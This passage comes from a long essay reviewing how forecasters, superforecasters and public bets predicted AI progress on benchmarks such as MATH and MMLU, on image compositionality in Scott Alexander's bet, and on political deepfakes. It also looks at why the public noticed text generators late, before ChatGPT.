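|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

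Both results outside the intervals were higher than forecast. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5% (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³). The results weren't fully independent, because a better language model tends to do better on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they would otherwise be.

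The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google had built by further training its large language model PaLM on scientific papers and web pages with formulas. Earlier collections of web text had often left such pages out. Minerva reasoned in writing, produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few to get it right, and Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, credited this step with almost 17 percentage points. The creators of MATH had written that substantial progress would take better algorithms and not just larger models. They were largely right, but the better methods arrived in less than 18 months.

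The Hypermind forecasters had expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva reached roughly the score they expected for 2025 about three years early. Wu, one of its developers, pointed this out on a discussion board two days after its release (Wu 2022, *Minerva*).

Progress fell short of the forecast only in robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately misleading input. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI's abilities were growing faster than its safety. This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the shortfall was four points on one benchmark and was within the forecasters' 90% interval.

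### Small prizes, narrow curves and a release on the closing day

Small rewards may partly explain the forecasters' errors. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each yearly forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a curve people could draw on some questions, which may have made their intervals too narrow.

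These problems may explain the MMLU miss but not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his forecast would have included the MMLU result if he could have used a wider curve. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with software that allowed any curve. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

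The size of the forecasters' error also depended on timing. The forecast of 12.7% proved far too low only because Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Minerva also beat the forecasts for 2023 and 2024, so those would have been too low even if the first deadline had fallen earlier. Last-minute timing did not affect the MMLU result, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had set the winning score three months before the deadline.

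The forecasters' main mistake on MATH was being too confident that progress would be slow on a new test that few people had yet tried to beat. According to Cotra and Piper, they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Forecasters who knew of that precedent would have had reason to predict a wider range of scores, even without knowing how Minerva would work.

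Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021 he wrote that their prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 "still just seems wild to me". He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse still, and recalled someone dismissing MATH as pointless because it was so far beyond the models. His suspicion is plausible, but nobody can check it because hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast.

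### The second round, to June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group preparing his own forecasts for June 2023, and published the reasoning. The best score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate would reach 85% by the deadline. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so the group assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. They also estimated how much each of several possible improvements might add, such as a better way of choosing among Minerva's solutions, and again got about 71%. Steinhardt then raised the median to 73%, closer to the 74% on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

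| Benchmark | Steinhardt's median | Metaculus median | Hypermind median in July 2022 | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | Similar to Steinhardt's | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a MATH score lower than the actual one and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score. Metaculus did slightly better. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was again far outside it, although Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* had described for Metaculus users how badly Hypermind's first forecast had missed.

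Steinhardt had expected the second miss. Minerva was better than Chinchilla at science questions, and he calculated that a model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2% on MMLU, which was higher than Hypermind's median forecast for a year later. Hypermind's forecasters could read his argument and had another month to correct the median, but they didn't raise it enough.

A well-calibrated forecaster would often get two results near the middle of the curve, but so would someone who draws every curve too wide. Steinhardt acknowledged that two questions were very few. He was also to judge any dispute about the MATH question, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy". His published reasoning gives a better idea of his skill. He correctly expected larger and better-trained models to bring gains on both tests, but he forgot that developers would also use more data.

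The rules also affected the MATH result. OpenAI had a better method for picking the right solution, which added about ten points, but had trained it on problems that the contest did not allow, so Steinhardt used the lower score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of forecasters, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants also tried to persuade one another.

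Superforecasters had a good record on general questions but a much less impressive one on AI. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

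| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four questions depended on progress in language models, so someone who underestimated that progress was likely to miss them all. Four unlikely results in a row would have been very bad luck only if the questions had been unrelated. The averages are therefore better evidence of one large mistake about AI than of general incompetence.

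Some of the superforecasters' difficulty came from not knowing about recent results. In their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark in 2024, their 95th percentile was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva had reached in summer 2022. They raised their forecasts after the discussions. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva before making them.

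Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups overestimated progress in these technologies, so neither expected all technology to advance slowly.

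Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Even so, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The combined forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. They are much less dependable for AI benchmarks. A no-change forecast for MATH made on 29 June 2022 would have been wrong by more than 40 points a day later. Steinhardt's trend of 2.9 points a month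 overshot the 2023 result by about 15 points.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so the tournament gives little reason to trust either the most or the least worried participants more on that subject.

Cotra and Piper also pointed to a forecast for 2030, in which both groups expected the most expensive training run by then to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought in 2023 that this was far too low and expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who assume that developers will spend little are also likely to underestimate what the resulting models can do.

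### Metaculus questions about other kinds of progress

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament with prizes, using questions about AI progress six months to more than six years ahead. The questions covered benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers and economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared those answers with the forecasts.

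Prieto recorded where each result fell on the forecast curve, as a percentile. Results should be spread evenly across the curves if forecasters have no bias, and cluster near the top if they expect too little progress. Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly enough that Prieto found no overall bias, but forecasters had erred in opposite directions on different subjects. They had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could have been due to chance.

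Some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and often lack the chips that AI developers use. Others concerned the number of new papers over six months, which depends heavily on the timing of conference deadlines. Overestimating these figures doesn't show that the forecasters expected better AI than developers produced. The tournament does show that they didn't give low estimates for everything connected with AI.

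The forecasts were not very precise. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. They beat a flat forecast, which treats every outcome as equally likely, about 70% of the time. A Metaculus employee objected that even a perfect forecast would often lose to a flat one. When someone throws two dice, for example, the correct probabilities beat a flat forecast only two times out of three, because the flat forecast scores better whenever an unlikely total such as 2 or 12 comes up. He also noted that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusually early for Metaculus. Within the tournament, however, longer waits did not make forecasts noticeably worse.

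An earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, done in July 2021, had even found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Lifland cited it in a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective* as a reason not to change his views too much because of the MATH and MMLU tests. That was reasonable at the time, but the two tests were more relevant to what language models could do than the average question in that analysis.

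### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Many forecasts made after 2022 were more accurate, as we would expect if forecasters had learned from that year. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI graded the answers. These people differed greatly from the superforecasters of 2022. Most followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, and half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

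| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
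| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was already out of date. Epoch AI calculated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if forecasters had started from that figure and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

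Participants also expected public concern to rise much more than it did, whereas they had underestimated revenue. People who were good at anticipating AI's test scores could still misjudge how much attention the public would give it. Participants who expected human-level AI early forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it late, so general optimism gave no clear advantage.

Forecasting errors in 2026 have mostly been underestimates, as before. In January, the best AI model had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours with ten months remaining, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought her forecast was much too low. The 95%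 interval for the new model's result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that result alone could not prove the forecast too low. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 test tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and outside these tests, models had already completed some well-specified projects that would take a person weeks.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster described making a similar error. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times longer than usual when the results were easy to check, but the actual factor was around 20.

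In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded ten other predictions that Cotra had made in January, five with an 80% chance and five with a 20% chance. Two of the 80% predictions had clearly come true, because AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. A third, that AI would make a simple visual novel from one paragraph of instructions, had probably come true. Among the 20% predictions, Cotra judged that AI had met one "in spirit" by proving new theorems good enough for a leading journal, but it had not met another, which was to organise a wedding.

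Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities did not look bad, however. If they were well calibrated, about four of the first five predictions and one of the second five should come true by the end of the year, and in August that was still quite possible. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in generating video.

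Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In November 2025, 21 people on Metaculus gave a median date of 2059 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof came a year after that forecast. A Metaculus question opened in 2024 had a median date in 2035 for AI solving any Millennium Prize problem by itself, though it also required publication in a journal. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. Only about 20 people answered each Metaculus question, so the medians are a weak measure of what the wider forecasting community believed. But a panel of experts had also given AI only a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027.

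Forecasters therefore still underpredicted results in mathematics, software and revenue, but they no longer usually did so for benchmarks. A forecaster who had raised every estimate after 2022 would have done worse on some of the 2025 questions.

### Test scores and the quality of generated text and images

Most of these forecasts concerned tests with right and wrong answers, which only partly reflect whether a model can write a good essay. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, readers could barely distinguish its short news articles from human ones, yet it scored only 44% on MMLU. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Readers' guesses could hardly have reflected this large gain in knowledge and reasoning, because they were already close to chance with GPT-3.

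Models can also be much better at solving problems than at writing up the solutions. When Cotra suggested in August 2026 that AI could now produce a paper for a leading mathematics journal, several people replied that it could find the proof but not explain it well enough. Cotra thought the writing might still be too poor at the end of the year. Forecasters could not have predicted this gap from the MATH scores that surprised them in 2022.

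A correct forecast of MMLU scores also could not have shown when the public would be able to use a capable chatbot. Chinchilla set the MMLU record in March 2022, but DeepMind did not offer it to the public. Cotra and Piper noted that experts became better at predicting benchmark scores after 2022, but many still failed to foresee what ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be able to do.

The record contains even less evidence about forecasts of image generation. Both visual benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest tested whether a program could recognise what was in a picture or video, not whether it could make one. DALL-E 2 and Imagen came out during the contest's first year without affecting any of its four results, so someone could have predicted all four scores perfectly without expecting that programs would soon produce photorealistic pictures from typed sentences.

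Forecasts about generated pictures and films are harder to score because somebody has to judge the results. One of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 was that AI might make a film longer than ten minutes that she could not easily tell from film festival entries. Her test is closer to what viewers care about than a recognition score is, but another judge might reach a different verdict. Metaculus had a similar question about generated images, but it concerned the outcome of a public bet.

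## What did public bets on generated images and videos settle?

The bet behind that Metaculus question began when Alexander, the blogger who had seen GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence, wanted a stained-glass design to print on window film. It would show the virtues of rationality in twelve parts. The artists he asked were unwilling to make it, so in 2022 he tried DALL-E 2, whose photorealistic pictures were impressing almost everyone who saw them.

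DALL-E 2 often drew the right things but combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven. Another prompt described a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The pictures contained most of these shapes and colours, but wrongly arranged. Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI models, later asked for a red cat sitting on a blue dog, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and in two of them the cat was sitting on the pig.

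Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which in image generation means combining several objects, attributes and relations exactly as the prompt says. Gwern suspected that DALL-E 2's design, which relied on the caption-matching model CLIP, had made its compositionality worse, but was not sure why. In May 2022 a commenter on the LessWrong post *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* pointed out that Google's new Imagen relied less on CLIP and used a much larger network to process the prompt. If DALL-E 2's design had caused the problem, a better design might soon fix it.

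### The terms of the bet

Alexander also thought the problems were temporary. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of them" and expected this to take a few months. A reader, Vitor, replied that DALL-E 2's mistakes showed it had no internal model of the world. Vitor thought that truly solving the problems was "AI-complete", or as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence, and offered to bet on it.

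Vitor also brought up Alexander's 2020 forecast that language models would have 100 trillion parameters in about two years. Alexander answered that he had not meant this precisely and that models with 10 trillion parameters now existed. Vitor looked into these models and found that they were built differently from GPT-3, which made the count misleading.

Alexander first offered $100 that an AI would draw the woman with the raven before 2025. Vitor wanted a broader test, with success on three of five prompts that combined things in different ways. Alexander then proposed these five:

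- **Stained glass:** a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth
- **Oil painting:** a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- **Digital art:** a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- **3D render:** an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- **Pixel art:** a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image generator either of them could access, chosen by Alexander. It would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle disagreements. Surge AI later wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but under the original terms the loser would pay $100, and Alexander gave the same figure when he collected.

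Ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier. A model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰). With that success rate on all five prompts, it would still pass the test about half the time. The written terms also left some ambiguous wording unresolved. One reader asked whether a man in a top hat or an astronaut in lipstick would count, since the grammar allows both.

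### Victory after three months, and its retraction

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had passed. Google did not offer Imagen to the public, but some of its employees had helped him run the prompts. He counted three successes for Imagen (the cat, the llama and the basketball), two for Parti (another Google model), and none for DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. To reach three successes, he had to accept a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

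Many readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, had his workers grade the pictures. Nine of the ten graders approved the best cat picture, which was the only clear pass. They split evenly on the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None saw a farmer or a cathedral in the basketball pictures, and most of the balls looked orange.

Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the fox wore lipstick or that the llama's bell was on its tail. The check was useful because people who know what a picture should contain can easily imagine seeing it. But the test was stricter than the bet required. Nobody guessed that the robot was looking at the cat either, but the graders who knew that prompt were mostly satisfied.

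In another comparison, 20 people judged Imagen's pictures against DALL-E 2's without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred Imagen on three prompts, one only slightly, and DALL-E 2 on the other two. Alexander's scores of three and zero had therefore exaggerated the difference between the models. He had also been grading a bet that he stood to win. In *Open Thread 245*, he withdrew the claim, apologised to Vitor and added it to his public list of mistakes.

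### The forecast for 2023

Alexander included the bet in his 2023 forecasting contest, where entrants predicted whether an image model would win it that year to Chen's satisfaction. In January 2024 Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and five graders judged ten pictures per prompt from each model. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat, with nine of ten pictures correct, and on the farmer, with two of ten.

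DALL-E 3 came close to a third success with the astronaut. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who did not know the prompt described a cherry or a tongue at its mouth, not lipstick. If the graders had accepted either picture, Alexander would have won. Some people who had bet on the outcome were furious with Chen.

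Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) drew 85 forecasters and resolved No. It displays an undated community forecast of 90%. The question was open from 22 December 2022 to 31 December 2023, so the forecast came after Alexander's retraction and before Surge AI's new test. It most likely dates from the end of 2023, because Metaculus normally leaves the last forecast on display when a question closes.

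What the forecasters got wrong depends on when they gave the 90% figure. At the start of 2023, they would have expected too much progress within a year. By late December, DALL-E 3 was already available, so they would mainly have misjudged what it could do or how strict the graders would be. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recalls a lower figure of 62% on prediction markets, also without a date. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 90% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.81, compared with 0.38 for a 62% forecast and 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

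These forecasters expected success too soon, whereas Hypermind's forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH. But one failed forecast says little about how good they were in general. Across all the contest's questions, Metaculus reached the 99.5th percentile, according to Alexander (2024), in *Who Predicted 2023?*

### The bet is won

In December 2024, Alexander counted three successes in pictures that someone else had made with Google's newer model, Imagen 3. The bell was finally on the llama's tail, but the fox still had no lipstick and the raven picture was not stained glass. A commenter who also tried Imagen 3 themselves thought it got every picture right except the one with the raven. Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

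On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT's image generator. Alexander counted five successes, all on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Surge AI's graders had been stricter about orange balls, but Alexander would still have won with four successes. He published the result in July.

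| Model and date of test | Graded by | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | No | No | No | No | No |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI | No | Yes | Split 5–5 | No | No |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
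| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander and Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexander correctly predicted that image models would improve, but he expected the problems to disappear in a few months, and even by his own grading of Imagen 3 it took about two and a half years. He would probably have lost the bet he first offered, because DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 both failed to draw the woman with the raven before 2025. When Vitor asked for three prompts out of five, Alexander gained five extra months and no longer needed the hardest picture.

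Vitor made a more fundamental mistake in thinking that drawing the five scenes was AI-complete, meaning that it required general human intelligence. GPT-4o could draw all five, although it fell well short of that intelligence. Vitor could still argue that five scenes are not the whole problem, and a much better-known critic made the same objection.

### What five prompts can show

The day after Alexander announced his win, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had used the word "master" to describe what he had bet on. He had been more careful in 2022, when he wrote that he did not want to claim Imagen had "fully mastered" compositionality.

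Marcus had two main arguments. First, the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them, or on similar pictures made for the purpose. Second, success on a few examples does not establish a general ability. He had already made the second argument to Alexander in June 2022, when he wrote that the real question was "not about the replicability of the specific strings", so he was not changing his standard after losing an argument.

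Marcus also tested GPT-4o himself. He asked it to draw five figures lined up on a stage: a person missing an arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

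Alexander had partly answered this in his announcement, where he described asking GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model did not get everything right. Alexander compared it to a person trying to keep a long request in mind after hearing it once, though he admitted he could not prove the comparison. He expected the problem to go away when a model could draw part of a scene, check the prompt and then continue. He thought human understanding was also pattern-matching, only with deeper patterns, so the remaining gap was one of degree.

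Both men's results could come from the same model. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would draw a scene with five details correctly 77% of the time, but one with 15 details only 46% of the time. That fits Alexander's view that longer prompts are harder only in degree. But at 46%, four failures in a row would happen only about 8% of the time. In Marcus's failures, the model also kept drawing bodies and bicycles in their usual form, which suggests a specific difficulty with unusual parts as well as with long lists.

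The argument that OpenAI trained on the bet's prompts is harder to assess. Marcus offered no evidence for it, and he reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the prompts. That success counts against training on the prompts as the whole explanation. He also found the model "markedly better" than DALL-E 2 in general.

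The bet is therefore good evidence that image generators had learned to handle short prompts with a few unusual combinations, but weak evidence about anything more complicated. During the negotiations, Vitor had suggested a stronger test using two interacting objects, each with two relevant properties. If they had agreed only on that format and written the prompts on the closing day, no developer could have trained on them. Instead, Alexander published five fixed prompts, some of them simpler than Vitor's format. The basketball prompt, for example, gives the ball one property, its red colour, and gives the farmer none.

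Marcus offered Alexander a new bet and predicted that failures like his would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That date has not arrived, and grading the prediction fairly would require a definition of "easy to find".

### A wager on deepfakes

Four years before Alexander and Vitor bet on what a program could draw, a group of AI researchers bet on what people would do with generated video. They disagreed about whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before someone exposed it. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the prize was a Manhattan cocktail for those who said yes and a tropical tiki drink for those who said no.

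Those who expected such a video had good technical reasons. Researchers could already imitate Barack Obama's voice, and a team at Stanford had just shown how to control a person's face in a video. Tim Hwang, who directed a programme on the ethics of AI at Harvard and MIT, thought there was an obvious financial interest in using the technology and asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

In *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, Hwang (2018) wrote in December that deepfakes had not appeared in the November midterm elections, so the people who had bet against one were set to win their tiki drinks. Hwang also bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections.

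A person who was right about the technology could still lose the bet. For the yes side to win, a program had to work, somebody had to make a fake of a candidate, the fake had to spread to millions of people, and nobody could expose it too soon. If each condition had a 60% chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of all four was only 13%.

People who wanted to mislead voters also had simpler methods that did not need a neural network. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* describes a video of the journalist Jim Acosta in which someone had sped up his arm movements to make him look aggressive. Another video was distorted to make Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, sound as if she were slurring her speech. Valley News reported that it passed three million views in 2019. That was more than the wager required, though some people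 may have watched it after journalists exposed the trick.

Two months before the 2020 vote, Hwang still looked likely to win his bet on that election. In *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*, Hwang and Watts (2020) reported that misleadingly edited videos were becoming a regular part of the campaign but that full deepfakes were not playing a major role. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), deceptive uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections around the world were again more limited than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

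By April 2026 deepfakes had become common in American politics. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that more than two dozen states had passed laws on political deepfakes, most of which only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI. The people who worried in 2018 were right that such videos would spread, but they expected it to happen several years too early.

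Deepfake videos may not be more deceptive than older kinds of fake news. In autumn 2020 researchers ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans. In one, some participants saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got a similar story as text, audio or a sketch by an impersonator. The deepfake was no more deceptive than the other versions, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

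## Why did most people notice late?

In May 2020 GPT-3 was already writing short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones, yet in December 2022 two thirds of Americans had heard nothing about AI that writes news. Text generators took much longer to reach the public than the people who bet in 2018 that a deepfake would soon fool millions of voters would have expected, because they assumed that a technique spreads quickly once it works. The table lists six explanations for the delay and what we would expect to see if each were the main one.

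| Explanation | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Developers restricted access | Attention jumps when a developer opens a model to everyone |
| The interfaces were awkward | Attention jumps when the same model becomes easier to use |
| Everyday assistants were far worse than the best systems | People judge AI by Alexa or Google Translate until they try something better |
| People distrusted selected samples and past hype | Many people have heard of the systems and dismissed them |
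| The pandemic and the war in Ukraine crowded out other news | AI coverage falls from early 2020 and recovers as those stories fade |
| New technologies normally spread slowly | Awareness and use climb gradually, with no sudden jump |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is the best test of them, because OpenAI suddenly changed the access and the interface, while the underlying model was already months old.

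### A year of open access

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, by dropping the waiting list for its API. The API already included models trained to follow instructions. The number of people tweeting under #AI stayed about level for another year, so the waiting list was probably not the main reason most people noticed late.

In June 2022 Simon Willison, the programmer who had admired the first DALL-E, asked on Twitter whether people had tried GPT-3. Willison (2022) reported in *How to use the GPT-3 language model* that the most common answer by a wide margin was "No, I don't know how to". He explained that anyone in a supported country with an email address and a phone could use it without writing code, through the "playground", a web page with a text box and a button. Each request cost a few cents, and new accounts came with $18 of credit, enough for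 360 requests at five cents each. Willison thought OpenAI had put people off by marketing the service as "the OpenAI API", which sounded like a lot of work.

The people who answered the programmer's Twitter poll were more likely than most to know how to try GPT-3, so if many of them didn't know, few other people can have known. The belief that the technology was out of reach persisted even after ChatGPT's launch. Plagiarism Today's *What Surprised me About AI* stated that producing any significant amount of AI text had previously taken a great deal of money or technical skill. That had stopped being true for someone who wanted a few pages when the waiting list ended.

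The playground was easy to open but hard to use well. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it often treated a request as the beginning of a web page. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave the example that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. In July 2020 the developer Arram Sabeti ran four slightly different prompts for a story five times each to show how much the quality could vary with the wording. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) called the existing ways of controlling such models "extremely limited". A newcomer who gave up after ten minutes could therefore underestimate the model.

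OpenAI largely fixed this in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained on human demonstrations and ratings of answers. Its answer to the Moon request began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, selected customers had tried InstructGPT in 2021. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced on 27 January 2022 that InstructGPT was now the default in the API.

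For the ten months before ChatGPT, anyone who signed up could use a model that followed plain requests. The table shows what OpenAI changed after that.

| | GPT-3, November 2021 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Paid, after a free credit | Paid, after a free credit | Free |
| Interface | Text box with settings, sold as an API | Text box with settings, sold as an API | Chat window |
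| Trained to follow instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on conversations | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. The company built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to produce replies that this network scored highly. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, but it also gave confident wrong answers. It might say it did not know something, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

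### What OpenAI expected

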